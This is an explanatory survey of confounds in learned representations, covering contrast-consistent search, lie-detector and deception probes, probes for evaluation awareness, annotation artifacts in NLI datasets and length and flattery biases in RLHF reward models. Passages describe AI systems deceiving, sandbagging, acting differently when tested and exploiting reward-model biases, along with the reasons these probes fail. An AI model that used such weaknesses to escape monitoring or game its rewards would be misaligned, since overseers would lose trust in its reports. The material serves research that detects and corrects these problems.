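Keeping only the high-variance directions can hurt or help on the same dataset, depending on the representation. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) fitted classifiers to Waterbirds using a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. Keeping just the top 20 principal components lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 51.3%. They then used group labels to train a linear encoder that separates bird information from background information. With most of the background information removed, high variance was a sign of useful information, and keeping the top 20 components of the bird part raised worst-group accuracy from 78.7% to 81.7%.

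*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also uses high-variance directions. Its method computes a covariance matrix that gives more weight to examples on which the classifier does badly, then corrects the classifier only along the matrix's top eigenvectors. This gave the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets without using group labels.

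Whitening can also make a classifier more likely to rely on a confound. In the toy example with a background of only ±0.1, the background has a variance of 0.01, so a contribution of 1 to the score requires a squared weight of 100, compared with 1 for the bird. After whitening, both require a squared weight of 1, so an L2 penalty no longer favors the bird over the background.

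## When a search for truth in a language model finds something else

Researchers have also searched the prominent directions in a language model's representations for what the model knows. A language model learns to continue text, including false text, so its answers don't always reflect what it has learned about the world. Researchers can train a probe on statements labeled true or false, but only where people can label them correctly. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method without labels called contrast-consistent search (CCS). Later experiments showed that CCS can easily find some other property of the text instead of truth.

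### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer at the end. For the question "Are cats mammals?", the text x⁺ ends in "Yes" and x⁻ ends in "No", so one is true and the other false. CCS runs both through the language model and takes the representation φ at the last word of each.

The most obvious difference between the two representations comes from the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. To remove it, CCS subtracts a separate average from each kind of text:

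φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average representation of all the texts that end in "Yes", and μ⁻ is the average for "No". A linear probe then converts each normalised representation into a probability p that the text is true. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could do this by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the confidence term pushes the smaller one toward 0. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The probe answers "yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5. The loss does not determine whether a high p means true or false, so Burns and colleagues scored both readings and reported the better score.

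They also tried a simpler method based on PCA. It computes φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) for every pair, finds the top principal component of these differences, and answers according to whether a pair's score on that component is above or below zero. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly and the PCA method 70.1%. Reading the answer from the model's own output gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels gave 83.7%.

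The two methods do similar things, as Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain. Let X and Y be the scores of φ̃(x⁺) and φ̃(x⁻) along some direction. Both average zero after normalisation, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A direction that fits the CCS objective therefore tends to have high variance among the differences, and both methods depend on truth being the most prominent feature in those differences.

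Burns and colleagues found some evidence that CCS finds more than the model's output reveals. When they put wrongly answered questions before each prompt, the output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But they noticed that correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the prefix may have lowered output accuracy only because it was unfamiliar.

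### Any yes-or-no property fits the loss

The case for CCS was that few features other than truth would satisfy both terms of the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them perfectly. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property, such as containing the letter z, and 0 if it doesn't. Now take the probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Substituting these into the loss gives

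consistency: [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = 0

confidence: min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0

The second line holds because, for every question q, either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is 0. Neither term of the loss can be negative, so no probe has a lower loss, and this probe answers every question with h(q).

A second theorem covers probes that are less than perfectly confident. For any probe and any other way of answering the questions, there is a second probe that has exactly the same loss but gives the other set of answers. Wherever the original probe disagrees with those answers, the second probe replaces both of its probabilities p with 1 − p, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum of the new pair is as far from 1 as the old sum was. The confidence term also stays the same in the version that Farquhar and colleagues used, which rewards probabilities near 1 as well as those near 0.

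These theorems don't show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find it. In practice, what the probe learns depends on which properties are prominent in the representation, so Farquhar and colleagues then changed which ones were prominent.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The experiments used three language models from 2022 or earlier: Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions. Besides CCS and the PCA method, they included k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters. Each method was fitted with 50 random seeds.

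The first task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each contrast pair consisted of the same review labeled "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. On Chinchilla, all three methods did well. Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, or chance, but PCA and k-means now accurately identified the added word. Many CCS probes identified it with 100% accuracy and others did not, depending only on the seed. Logistic regression with labels still classified the reviews well, so the sentiment was still in the representation.

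The extra word matters even though it is the same in both texts of a pair and should cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Laurito and colleagues explain that a model can also represent combinations of features. Suppose one number in the representation is +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. The difference within a pair is then +2 for every Banana review and −2 for every Shed review. Because each word appears in half of the pairs, this number averages zero, so the normalisation does not remove it.

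In this task, truth is also a combination of the label with a property of the question, because a text is true if its label matches the review. CCS has no way to select the combination the researcher wants.

The second experiment used a more natural distraction. In the prompt, Farquhar and colleagues introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. The instruction-tuned model was more resistant, showing a clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected only whether the label at the end repeated the word Alice had used, rather than anything about her beliefs.

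In the third experiment, Alice sorted texts by topic and gave her opinion only indirectly. The examples in the prompt showed her avoiding the answer "company" because she opposed capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. PCA and k-means stayed accurate, as did all the methods on the instruction-tuned model, so this result is much less general than the first two.

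Finally, they changed only the instructions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the methods did poorly on Chinchilla with a plain prompt and better when the prompt asked for literal, careful answers, whether or not it attributed those answers to a "Professor Smith". Finding the better prompt requires checking answers against labels, which CCS was supposed to make unnecessary.

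### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix called cluster normalisation, which averages the two representations in each pair, sorts these averages into clusters, then subtracts each cluster's own μ⁺ and μ⁻ and rescales the cluster. Since every pair contains one true and one false text, truth should largely cancel from the averages, while "Banana" or "Shed" remains and determines the clusters. In the example above, the troublesome number is +1 in every x⁺ of the Banana cluster and −1 in every x⁻, so subtracting the cluster's μ⁺ and μ⁻ removes it. Sentiment remains because it varies within the cluster.

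The accuracies on Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, were:

| Test | CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | PCA method | PCA method with cluster normalisation | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random words** | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| **Alice's stated opinion** | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| **Plain prompt** | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
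| **Professor prompt** | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Cluster normalisation made no real difference to the effect of prompt wording, because no distracting feature varies between the questions. Laurito and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the failure with Alice's implied opinion on any of three models. CCS was accurate on all three with either normalisation. Cluster normalisation does not distinguish what a model knows from what a character it simulates would know.

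Subtracting each cluster's averages should also fail when the distraction is a confound. In these tests, the random words and Alice's opinions had nothing to do with the right answers. If Alice were always right, each cluster would contain reviews of only one sentiment, and subtracting the cluster's averages would remove the sentiment too. The same problem arises when all the patients are in one batch and all the controls are in another.

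### Lie detectors with labels

A probe trained on texts labelled true or false may learn some feature other than truth that separates the training examples. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this with linear probes from earlier work, which differ mainly in their training data. They collected 8,916 answers from three language models. Each model answered factual questions once as an ordinary assistant and once in the role of a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

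They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an assistant. They chose this definition because, in practice, a user sees the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a role. One could object that a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying in the ordinary sense.

In the simplest test, the true answers follow the assistant prompt and the false ones follow the character prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. For a stricter test, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same character prompt. This removes the prompt as a clue but creates new confounds, since the true answer is now both the less likely one and the one that disobeys the prompt. They therefore built three further datasets, each of which sets truth against one possible confound:

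- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more likely than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but may or may not say it.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The right answer is in round brackets, and the wrong answer is in square ones.

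The scores below are AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers to "Did you lie?"** | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| **True facts after honest or dishonest instructions** | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
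| **Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest** | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| **Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt** | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| **Simple true and false statements** | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| **Simple statements plus forced wrong answers** | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first two probes fell below chance once both answers followed the same prompt, and their training data help to explain why. The "Did you lie?" probe was trained on a model prompted to be honest or deceptive. The second probe's training examples were the same true facts after opposite instructions, so they included no false statements.

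The compliance test was the hardest. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and the exception ranked answers backwards on some of the other tests. A probe that scores near 0 may still respond to truth, but compliance, or something about the brackets, outweighs it.

The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. They added training questions where the prompt instructs the model to answer incorrectly, and labeled both possible answers by their correctness. In these examples, the correct answer is less likely and goes against the prompt's instruction, so the probe can't rely on likelihood or compliance to identify it. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect scores on the confound tests are partly a result of this design. The score of 0.976 with the flat-earthers and physicians is better evidence, because the probe's training data contained no such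 characters.

The three datasets don't cover every confound. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

### Probes on unfamiliar kinds of deception

One can also look for confounds by testing a probe on a different kind of deception, where the accidental features of its training data are likely to be absent. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's representations of role-playing scenarios. They then tested it on three other datasets, two involving insider trading and one involving sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

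| Dataset | Probe trained on role-playing | Probe trained on the dataset itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Insider trading, report** | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| **Insider trading, confirmation** | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| **Sandbagging** | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The second column comes from probes that used only the top 100 principal components of the role-playing data. Those components therefore contained enough information to detect deception in all three datasets, but the role-playing probe weighted them badly.

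Yoo and Skapars then searched for a better subset of components, using labels from the new datasets to choose the subset but only role-playing examples to fit the probe. The AUC rose to 0.929 on the insider trading reports with about 15 components, and to 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14. The same number of components with the highest variance did far worse on both. Neither a component's variance nor its weight in the original probe predicted whether it would be useful on the new datasets.

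An auditor without labels for the new dataset can't run that search. For each component, Yoo and Skapars instead showed a language model the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-playing examples, and asked it to describe how the two groups differed and rate how well that difference would generalise. A probe on the 19 best-rated components reached 0.881 on the reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. Inspecting extreme examples also helps to identify nuisance components, and in both uses the resulting descriptions can be plausible but wrong. Yoo and Skapars did not test the descriptions by intervening on the components.

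Changes in style also affect these probes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding varied styles to the training data raised the AUC on unseen styles by about 0.06 for models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of training prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variance in probe performance. They recommend a separate probe for each kind of deception instead of a universal one.

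### Probes for awareness of being tested

If a model recognised tests and behaved differently during them, its test results would be misleading. Several researchers have therefore trained probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary requests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.816 for one such probe. As controls, it reports 0.517 for random probes, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters, and concludes that the probe does not merely exploit spurious correlations.

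Those controls were too narrow. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier on the words in the same prompts, ignoring word order, and it scored 0.993. The test prompts were artificial multiple-choice questions, with words such as "choice", while the others were real requests, with words such as "write". The probe may not have relied on these words, because, unlike Noël's classifier, it was not trained on this set's labels. But a high score on these prompts is weak evidence that a model recognises tests.

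In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's format from its purpose. She trained an ordinary probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell standard benchmark questions apart from chat requests of similar length. She then had another language model rewrite chat requests as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting the requests in a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout rather than the tone.

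Devbunova next trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all the conversational test prompts, whereas the first probe had recognised none of them. However, those conversational prompts were all opening lines from one dialogue dataset, so the new probe could have learned to recognise that dataset. The new probe also classified none of the prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests.

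The labels also pose a problem because they record where a prompt came from, which a model can't always infer from the text. A chat request rewritten with four answer options looks like a test question, and a model could reasonably treat it as one. The 94.5% therefore shows that the probe follows format, but not that the model has misunderstood its situation.

Another control is to match the prompts more closely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same task, style, length and topic, and differ only in wording that suggests a test or ordinary use. The four evaluation datasets are separate from these pairs. This design rules out many confounds, but someone still has to choose the wording.

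Noël measured how much that choice matters. He wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, giving 36 combinations, and applied them all to the same task text. For each combination, he subtracted the average representation of the ordinary prompts from that of the test prompts and used the result as a probe direction. Directions computed with the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. Changing the wording lowered the similarity to 0.37.

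The wording also determined the conclusion about model size. Two earlier studies had conflicting results on whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Across four Qwen2.5 models, Noël found correlations between score and size ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Of the 36 combinations, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Four models are very few for a correlation, but both signs also appeared in two other model families.

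He also repeated one of those studies' measurements with shuffled labels, a version of the control tasks that researchers use for probes. The original direction is the average difference between paired prompts. Noël flipped the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging, which destroys the meaning of the direction but keeps everything else:

d = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ randomly +1 or −1

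Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the representations of the two prompts in pair i. The score was the AUC's largest distance from 0.5 across the layers, so even a meaningless direction can score well if it does so by chance in one of many layers. The shuffled directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. None of the four models clearly beat its shuffled control under both of two plausible prompt formats.

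Noël concludes only that a score from one wording can't be used to compare models, not that models are unaware of being tested. More test items alone would hardly help, because each model responds differently to each wording. He estimates that a reliable comparison would need about nine combinations of wording if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. With the much smaller differences he measured among the Qwen2.5 models, no number of wordings would be enough without more test items.

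## How annotators' habits enter the data and the model

Noël's results depended on one author's choice of words. Training data have the same weakness on a larger scale, because a few people often write or label most of the examples. Each has habits, such as a favorite phrase or a preference for long answers. When a habit appears more often with one label than with others, it becomes a confound, and a model can learn the habit instead of the task.

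A well-known case is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 sentence pairs for the same task as MultiNLI. Crowd workers read a photo caption (the premise) and wrote three new sentences (the hypotheses). Given the caption, one had to be definitely true (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the sample answers "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

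Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on the premise, so without it the classifier should have done no better than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI it got 67.0% right, compared with 34.3% for guessing. On MultiNLI it got 53.9% right on the kinds of text it was trained on and 52.3% on other kinds, compared with about 35% for guessing.

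The words that predict each label suggest how the workers wrote their hypotheses. Entailments often contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which workers probably substituted for words like "dog", "guitar" and "beach". The example in the instructions used both "animals" and "outdoors", and Gururangan and colleagues think that it primed the workers. Neutral sentences add plausible details, with words such as "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because". Contradictions contain the negation words also found in MultiNLI, as well as "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs. The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer.

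Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts. The artifacts do not make any single example wrong. If two dogs are running through a field, it is true that there are animals outdoors. Deleting the examples whose labels can be guessed from artifacts can backfire. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would make the word a clue to the other two classes. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the artifacts across the labels.

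### What a partial-input baseline can show

The hypothesis-only classifier is an example of a partial-input baseline, a procedure described in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019). The auditor chooses a part of the input that should not be enough to find the answer, removes everything else from the training and test examples, then trains a new model from scratch and tests it. High accuracy means that this part of the input contains a clue to the answer. The test takes few resources and is often positive. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label in six of ten datasets for this task.

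The result's implications for a model that sees the whole input are less clear. Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on its hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But the hard examples may also be hard for other reasons, such as an ambiguous premise. A model that used only the classifier's clues would have scored close to zero on them, so the full models must also have used other information.

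Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether NLI models ignore the premise. They compared a partial-input baseline to a person learning a task from examples with the context removed. That person can only learn the artifacts, but might well have learned the task properly from complete examples. They took 300 SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only or simple word-based model had got right, and rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed. For instance, the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert became true when they moved her from a green field to the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would get all of the rewritten examples wrong.

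The language model RoBERTa, trained on complete SNLI examples, was 76% to 90% accurate for five of the six changes of label. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when a neutral example became an entailment. So RoBERTa used the premise in most cases, though the wording of neutral hypotheses may still have misled it. Its overall accuracy on SNLI was 91%, compared with 70% for the hypothesis-only version.

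A gap like that is a net figure, because the full model gets some examples right that the baseline misses and may miss some that the baseline gets right. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting these gains and losses separately. It also notes that a successful baseline shows only that a clue exists.

A dataset can still contain shortcuts when a baseline that sees only part of the input fails. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The pair of code words determined the label, but each word alone appeared equally often with all three labels, as in XOR. A model that sees both sentences can therefore label every example correctly without understanding either, but the code words don't help a model that sees only one sentence.

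A milder effect appears in the real data. A hypothesis-only model based on BERT, another language model, scored 70.1% on SNLI. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, although the noun would seem useless to a person.

### Recognising the annotator

Artifacts in SNLI are habits that many workers share. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for the habits of individual workers in MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. They first trained BERT with and without a code that identified each example's author. They then held out all the examples by a group of five less productive workers, and compared accuracy on these with accuracy on a random held-out set of the same size. They did this for five groups in each dataset:

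| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without author code (%) | Accuracy with author code (%) | Change on new annotators (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenBookQA** | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2 | 56.4 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| **CommonsenseQA** | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6 | 55.3 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| **MultiNLI** | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9 | 84.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The gain from the author code on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12), but the other two gains were statistically significant. In MultiNLI the code is of little use by itself, because workers write hypotheses for all three labels. It presumably helps because the model can link it to how a particular worker tends to phrase a contradiction.

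A model can often recognise the author from the text, so it may not need the code. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify the five most productive workers in each dataset. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if the model finds all of a worker's examples and attributes no others to that worker. The scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA. On OpenBookQA, the model scored 0.8 for the worker who had written 24% of the dataset. On MultiNLI, where no one wrote more than a tenth of the examples, all the scores were below 0.5.

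The measured losses on new annotators are somewhat imprecise. The 23-point loss comes from only about 44 questions, although all five groups in OpenBookQA showed a large loss. The losses may also arise because some workers write harder examples than average. To check, Geva and colleagues held out one productive worker at a time, then moved between 10% and 30% of that worker's examples into the training set without changing the set's size. If the examples were only harder, training on some of them should not help much. On the two question sets, doing so raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, so the model had needed to see how the worker writes. On MultiNLI it made almost no difference, so the losses there were probably due mostly to difficulty.

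Geva and colleagues recommend annotator-disjoint splits, in which no annotator contributes to both the training and the test set. This is easy, but only if the data collectors recorded who wrote each example. The split cannot reveal habits that all the annotators share. If everyone read the same instructions about animals outdoors, the test annotators will write "outdoors" too, and the model will do well on their examples for the wrong reason.

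### How a taste becomes a direction in a reward model

Annotators also shape chatbots by choosing between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices, usually by the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

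The chatbot then trains to produce answers with high scores.

The score is typically a weighted sum of the numbers in the answer's representation, r = wᵀh. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the representations of the preferred and the rejected answer, then each pair pushes the weights w in the direction

(h⁺ − h⁻) / (1 + e^(r⁺ − r⁻))

At the start of training, all the scores are about equal, so every pair has the same factor of ½ and w moves toward the average of h⁺ − h⁻. Suppose one number in the representation encodes length, the answers in each pair differ by 1 on it, and people choose the longer answer 60% of the time. The average difference in that number is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The features that make an answer correct vary from question to question, so much of their effect cancels out in the average, but length is always encoded in the same direction. The weights therefore gain a component along length,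 which makes the score rise with length. A preference for bullet points or for agreement with the user can enter in the same way. Training usually changes the representation as well, so this describes only the first steps.

A mild preference can then have a large effect. If a reward model's only input were which answer is longer, it would fit the 60% preference for longer answers with a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. But a chatbot that maximises the score would lengthen every answer, even where people preferred the shorter one.

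### How much of the reward is length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this with 7-billion-parameter language models. They used three preference datasets: WebGPT, in which humans chose between long answers to questions; Stack, in which upvotes ranked technical answers; and RLCD, which contains dialogues in which a language model was instructed to write both the good and the bad answers. After RLHF, the answers scored higher but were also longer.

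To separate the two effects, they grouped the answers by length in steps of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then compared the average score before and after training within each group:

non-length gain = Σ_b n_b(r̄_b,after − r̄_b,before) / Σ_b n_b

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b. Dividing this by the total rise in the score gives the share of the gain that remains at equal length:

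| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average tokens before and after RLHF** | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| **Share of reward gain at equal length** | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| **Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer** | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| **Accuracy of the reward model** | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| **Win rate over the original model, ordinary RLHF** | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| **Win rate over the original model, length as the only reward** | 56% | 59% | 64% |

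On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. Answer lengths before and after training hardly overlapped, which makes the comparison within groups of similar length shaky. But even in a run that kept the model closer to the original, the method attributed only 15.1% of the gain to anything other than length. A longer answer can also be better because it contains more information, and this method attributes any such improvement to length.

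The last row comes from runs that rewarded only how close an answer came to a target length. These did about as well as ordinary RLHF. The judges were language models, which may favor length, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Training for length evidently changed something else about the answers too.

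Singhal and colleagues also tried balancing the data so that the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT this reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On Stack, however, the chatbot trained with the balanced reward model gave shorter answers than the original and beat ordinary RLHF in 57% of comparisons.

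### Baselines from style alone

The rule of always choosing the longer answer is the preference-data version of a hypothesis-only classifier. An auditor can extend it to other features of style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold text, and measures the share of an answer's words that also occur in the question. The auditor can fit a logistic regression that predicts people's choices from the differences in these measures between two answers, then test it on new prompts. If the regression is nearly as accurate as the reward model, the reward model's accuracy on that test set is little evidence that it judges content. The auditor can then separately examine the pairs in which people chose the answer that the regression ranks lower.

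As with SNLI, this shows only what a model could have learned from style. A correlation between length and a trained model's scores does not show what the model did learn, because better answers are sometimes longer. For example, in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using a correct answer of ordinary length, a wrong answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. An older model, based on DeBERTa, had a strong preference for padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent this, had overcorrected and ranked padded correct answers below wrong ones too often. Yet on a general benchmark, the scores of one of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, had a positive correlation of 0.27 with length.

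Fein and colleagues also found the length direction by subtracting the average representation of the ordinary correct answers from that of the padded ones. They then removed the component along this direction from every representation. The older model's correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy across the five models on the general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

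Agreement with the user was harder to remove. On questions the reward models could answer correctly on their own, they agreed with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a single direction did not reduce this error without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

### Pairs with equal content and different style

Testing what a reward model responds to requires pairs of answers that differ only in the suspected feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness:

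1. Have a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, for example by adding jargon.
2. Have it rewrite the result again without the feature. Both versions have then gone through the rewriting model, so its own style should not distinguish them.
3. Record how often the reward model prefers the exaggerated version.
4. Ask people to judge the same pairs, by majority vote of three, and count how often the model disagrees with them.

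The fourth step matters because some preferences are reasonable. The preference models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually preferred it too, and the reward models' choices differed from theirs in only about 15% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time. Language models used as judges chose the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

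Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a slight imbalance compared with how often the models disagreed with people about jargon. Across the five features, exaggerating a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices on the test pairs and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. So the training data may explain the direction of the models' bias but not, by itself, its size.

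These pairs also need controls. A judge that sees both answers at once may favor whichever comes first. *Judging the Judges* (2026) originally put the formatted answer first in all its style pairs, and had to run them again in the opposite order to separate the effect of formatting from that of position. It also includes shortened answers with information missing. A judge that favors length and one that favors completeness will both reject these answers, but only the first should also prefer padded ones. To keep length from confounding tests of other features, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) excludes pairs in which the rejected answer is more than twice as long as the chosen one.

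A test for bias toward agreement that compares only one pair of answers may depend too much on their wording. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) instead samples 64 answers that agree with a user's misconception and 64 that correct it, then compares their average scores. The agreeing answers had the higher average for a significant portion of prompts.

Correcting a reward model's bias toward one feature may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Beigi and colleagues that answers exploiting a reward model's bias toward length have nearly the same representations as answers exploiting its bias toward agreement. A chatbot trained to exploit one of these biases also exploited the other more.

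### When a language model is the annotator

Language models now write and label much of this data, and their habits can be more uniform than people's. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B a slightly modified version of the SNLI workers' instructions. Hypothesis-only classifiers based on BERT reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written original. In GPT-4's version, "swimming" appeared about 16,000 times in roughly 134,000 hypotheses, and 92% of the hypotheses containing it were contradictions. The labels were mostly right, and in a sample Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's, slightly more than for SNLI.

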